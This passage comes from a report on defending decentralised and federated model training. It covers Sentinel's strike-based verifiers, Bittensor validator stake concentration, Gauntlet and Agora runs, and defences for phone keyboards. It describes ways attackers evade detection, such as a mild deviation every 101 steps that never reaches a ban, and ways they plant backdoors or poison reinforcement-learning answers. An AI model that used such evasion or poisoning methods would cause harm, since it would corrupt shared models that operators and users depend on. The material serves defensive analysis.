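*Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the attested-training system of the same name, addresses a similar problem by monitoring the results that pass between stages in a design like Agora's. Trusted verifiers compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. They ban a participant immediately for an extreme deviation. For a milder one, they add a mark to its record, and they ban it at five marks, but they remove one mark after 100 clean steps in a row.

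This protects honest participants from a ban after a few accidents. But an attacker that sends one mildly abnormal result every 101 steps would never reach five marks. The attacker might not gain much, since the verifiers can still block each result they flag. The system also requires every participant to be honest during an initial period, while it learns what is normal.

### Dishonest validators

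A validator can do more harm than a peer because it chooses whose updates count. Bittensor therefore has several validators, each of which deposits tokens as a stake. The network limits each validator's scores to a median weighted by stake. If three validators hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of the stake, the largest determines the median alone. Honest validators can outvote colluding ones as long as no colluding group holds more than half the stake.

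Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, found that stake was very unevenly distributed in Bittensor, which consists of separate markets called subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of accounts held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of accounts could form a majority. The data end in February 2025, just before a major change to the network. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI.

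Even a fair distribution wouldn't have fully protected the first Gauntlet run. For simplicity, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of selected peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers downloaded. The median protected payments but not that list, so a dishonest validator in that role could have selected only its own peers. Any honest peer that refused to follow the list would have fallen out of sync with the model and lost points.

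Others might have noticed, because the updates were public. Anyone who kept copies could repeat the loss tests and show that the validator had passed over better updates. They could also trace a backdoor to the pseudonyms used to plant it, though not to the people behind them.

Control of the network is also in dispute. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over it (The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026)). Covenant AI also alleged that Steeves could suspend payments to subnets, which he denied, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Steeves and Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, both helped write the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

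### Evidence on deliberate attacks

The live runs provide much better evidence about faults and free-riding than about sabotage. On average, about seven active peers per round didn't contribute to Covenant-72B, although the run usually had free places. Some had failed a check or sent poor updates, and the validator flagged others for suspected copying. The researchers don't report how many belonged to each group, or whether any were trying to damage the model.

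In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues ran controlled tests of the loss rating on three peers. One trained normally, one used twice as much text, and one was three rounds behind. The ratings distinguished them correctly, but none was an attacker. Lidin and colleagues also report that equalising the lengths of updates greatly reduced the effect of misbehaving peers in practice, but they give no figures.

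Agora's public run also reveals little about sabotage. Fewer than 0.5 percent of rejections, or at most about 17,000 requests, had causes other than a full run or a malformed request. This category combines modified clients with outdated ones, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens, and it excludes any modified client that the check failed to recognise.

Deliberate attacks appear mainly in simulations. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their system against more than 75 attack set-ups, with hostile participants doing things such as sending random numbers, reversing signs or repeating old results. The system reliably detected the most damaging attacks but missed some weak ones. Missing weak attacks is acceptable if the attacker wants to stop training, because they do little to disrupt it. It is more worrying with backdoors, which can do harm without disrupting training.

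*Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for writing good answers. Participants shared only written answers, not updates, but attackers could still poison the model. Two defences stopped some of the attacks, including all those aimed at a particular subject area. One checked the probability the model assigned to each answer, and the other used another language model as a judge.

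### What could work on phones

Limiting the length of updates carries over to phones most easily, and operators of federated learning on phones already do it. But they shouldn't make all updates equally long, as the first Gauntlet run did. Lidin and colleagues could do that because every peer trained on similar text. On phones, equalizing lengths would enlarge the update of someone who had typed three sentences until it counted as much as anyone else's.

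The loss test requires access to each update, which secure aggregation prevents but a trusted execution environment could allow. The test would also need text that represents all users, and FLTrust's clean data presents the same difficulty.

With secure aggregation, the server could still test the sum of a whole group's updates and discard the group if the loss rose. This would work against an attack strong enough to damage the model immediately. But if 0.1 percent of phones were hostile and each group had 300 phones, discarding every group that contained a hostile phone would waste about a quarter of the honest work. A single update of limited length would also seldom change the sum enough to raise the loss detectably.

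The copying test has no equivalent on phones, because the operator doesn't assign the training text and can't read it. Ratings would also help little, because each phone takes part too rarely and the operator may be unable to link its contributions to one another. With γ at 0.9, two good results would raise a new phone's record from 0 to only 0.19.

Paying participants would give people a reason to enrol fake clients, and it would make anonymity harder because the operator would need somewhere to send the money. If payment depended on how much a contribution lowered the loss on the operator's own sample, it would reward people for typing text like what the operator already had, and speakers of rare languages would earn the least.

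Behaviour tests are more promising because the operator can run them on the finished model without seeing anyone's update. CHORUS wouldn't suit a small keyboard model, which can't learn from examples in a prompt as a large language model can. But before releasing a new version, the operator could give both the old and new versions thousands of phrases that an attacker might target, such as "my bank is" or "I'm voting for", and compare their suggestions. This would miss attacks on any phrase left out of the test.
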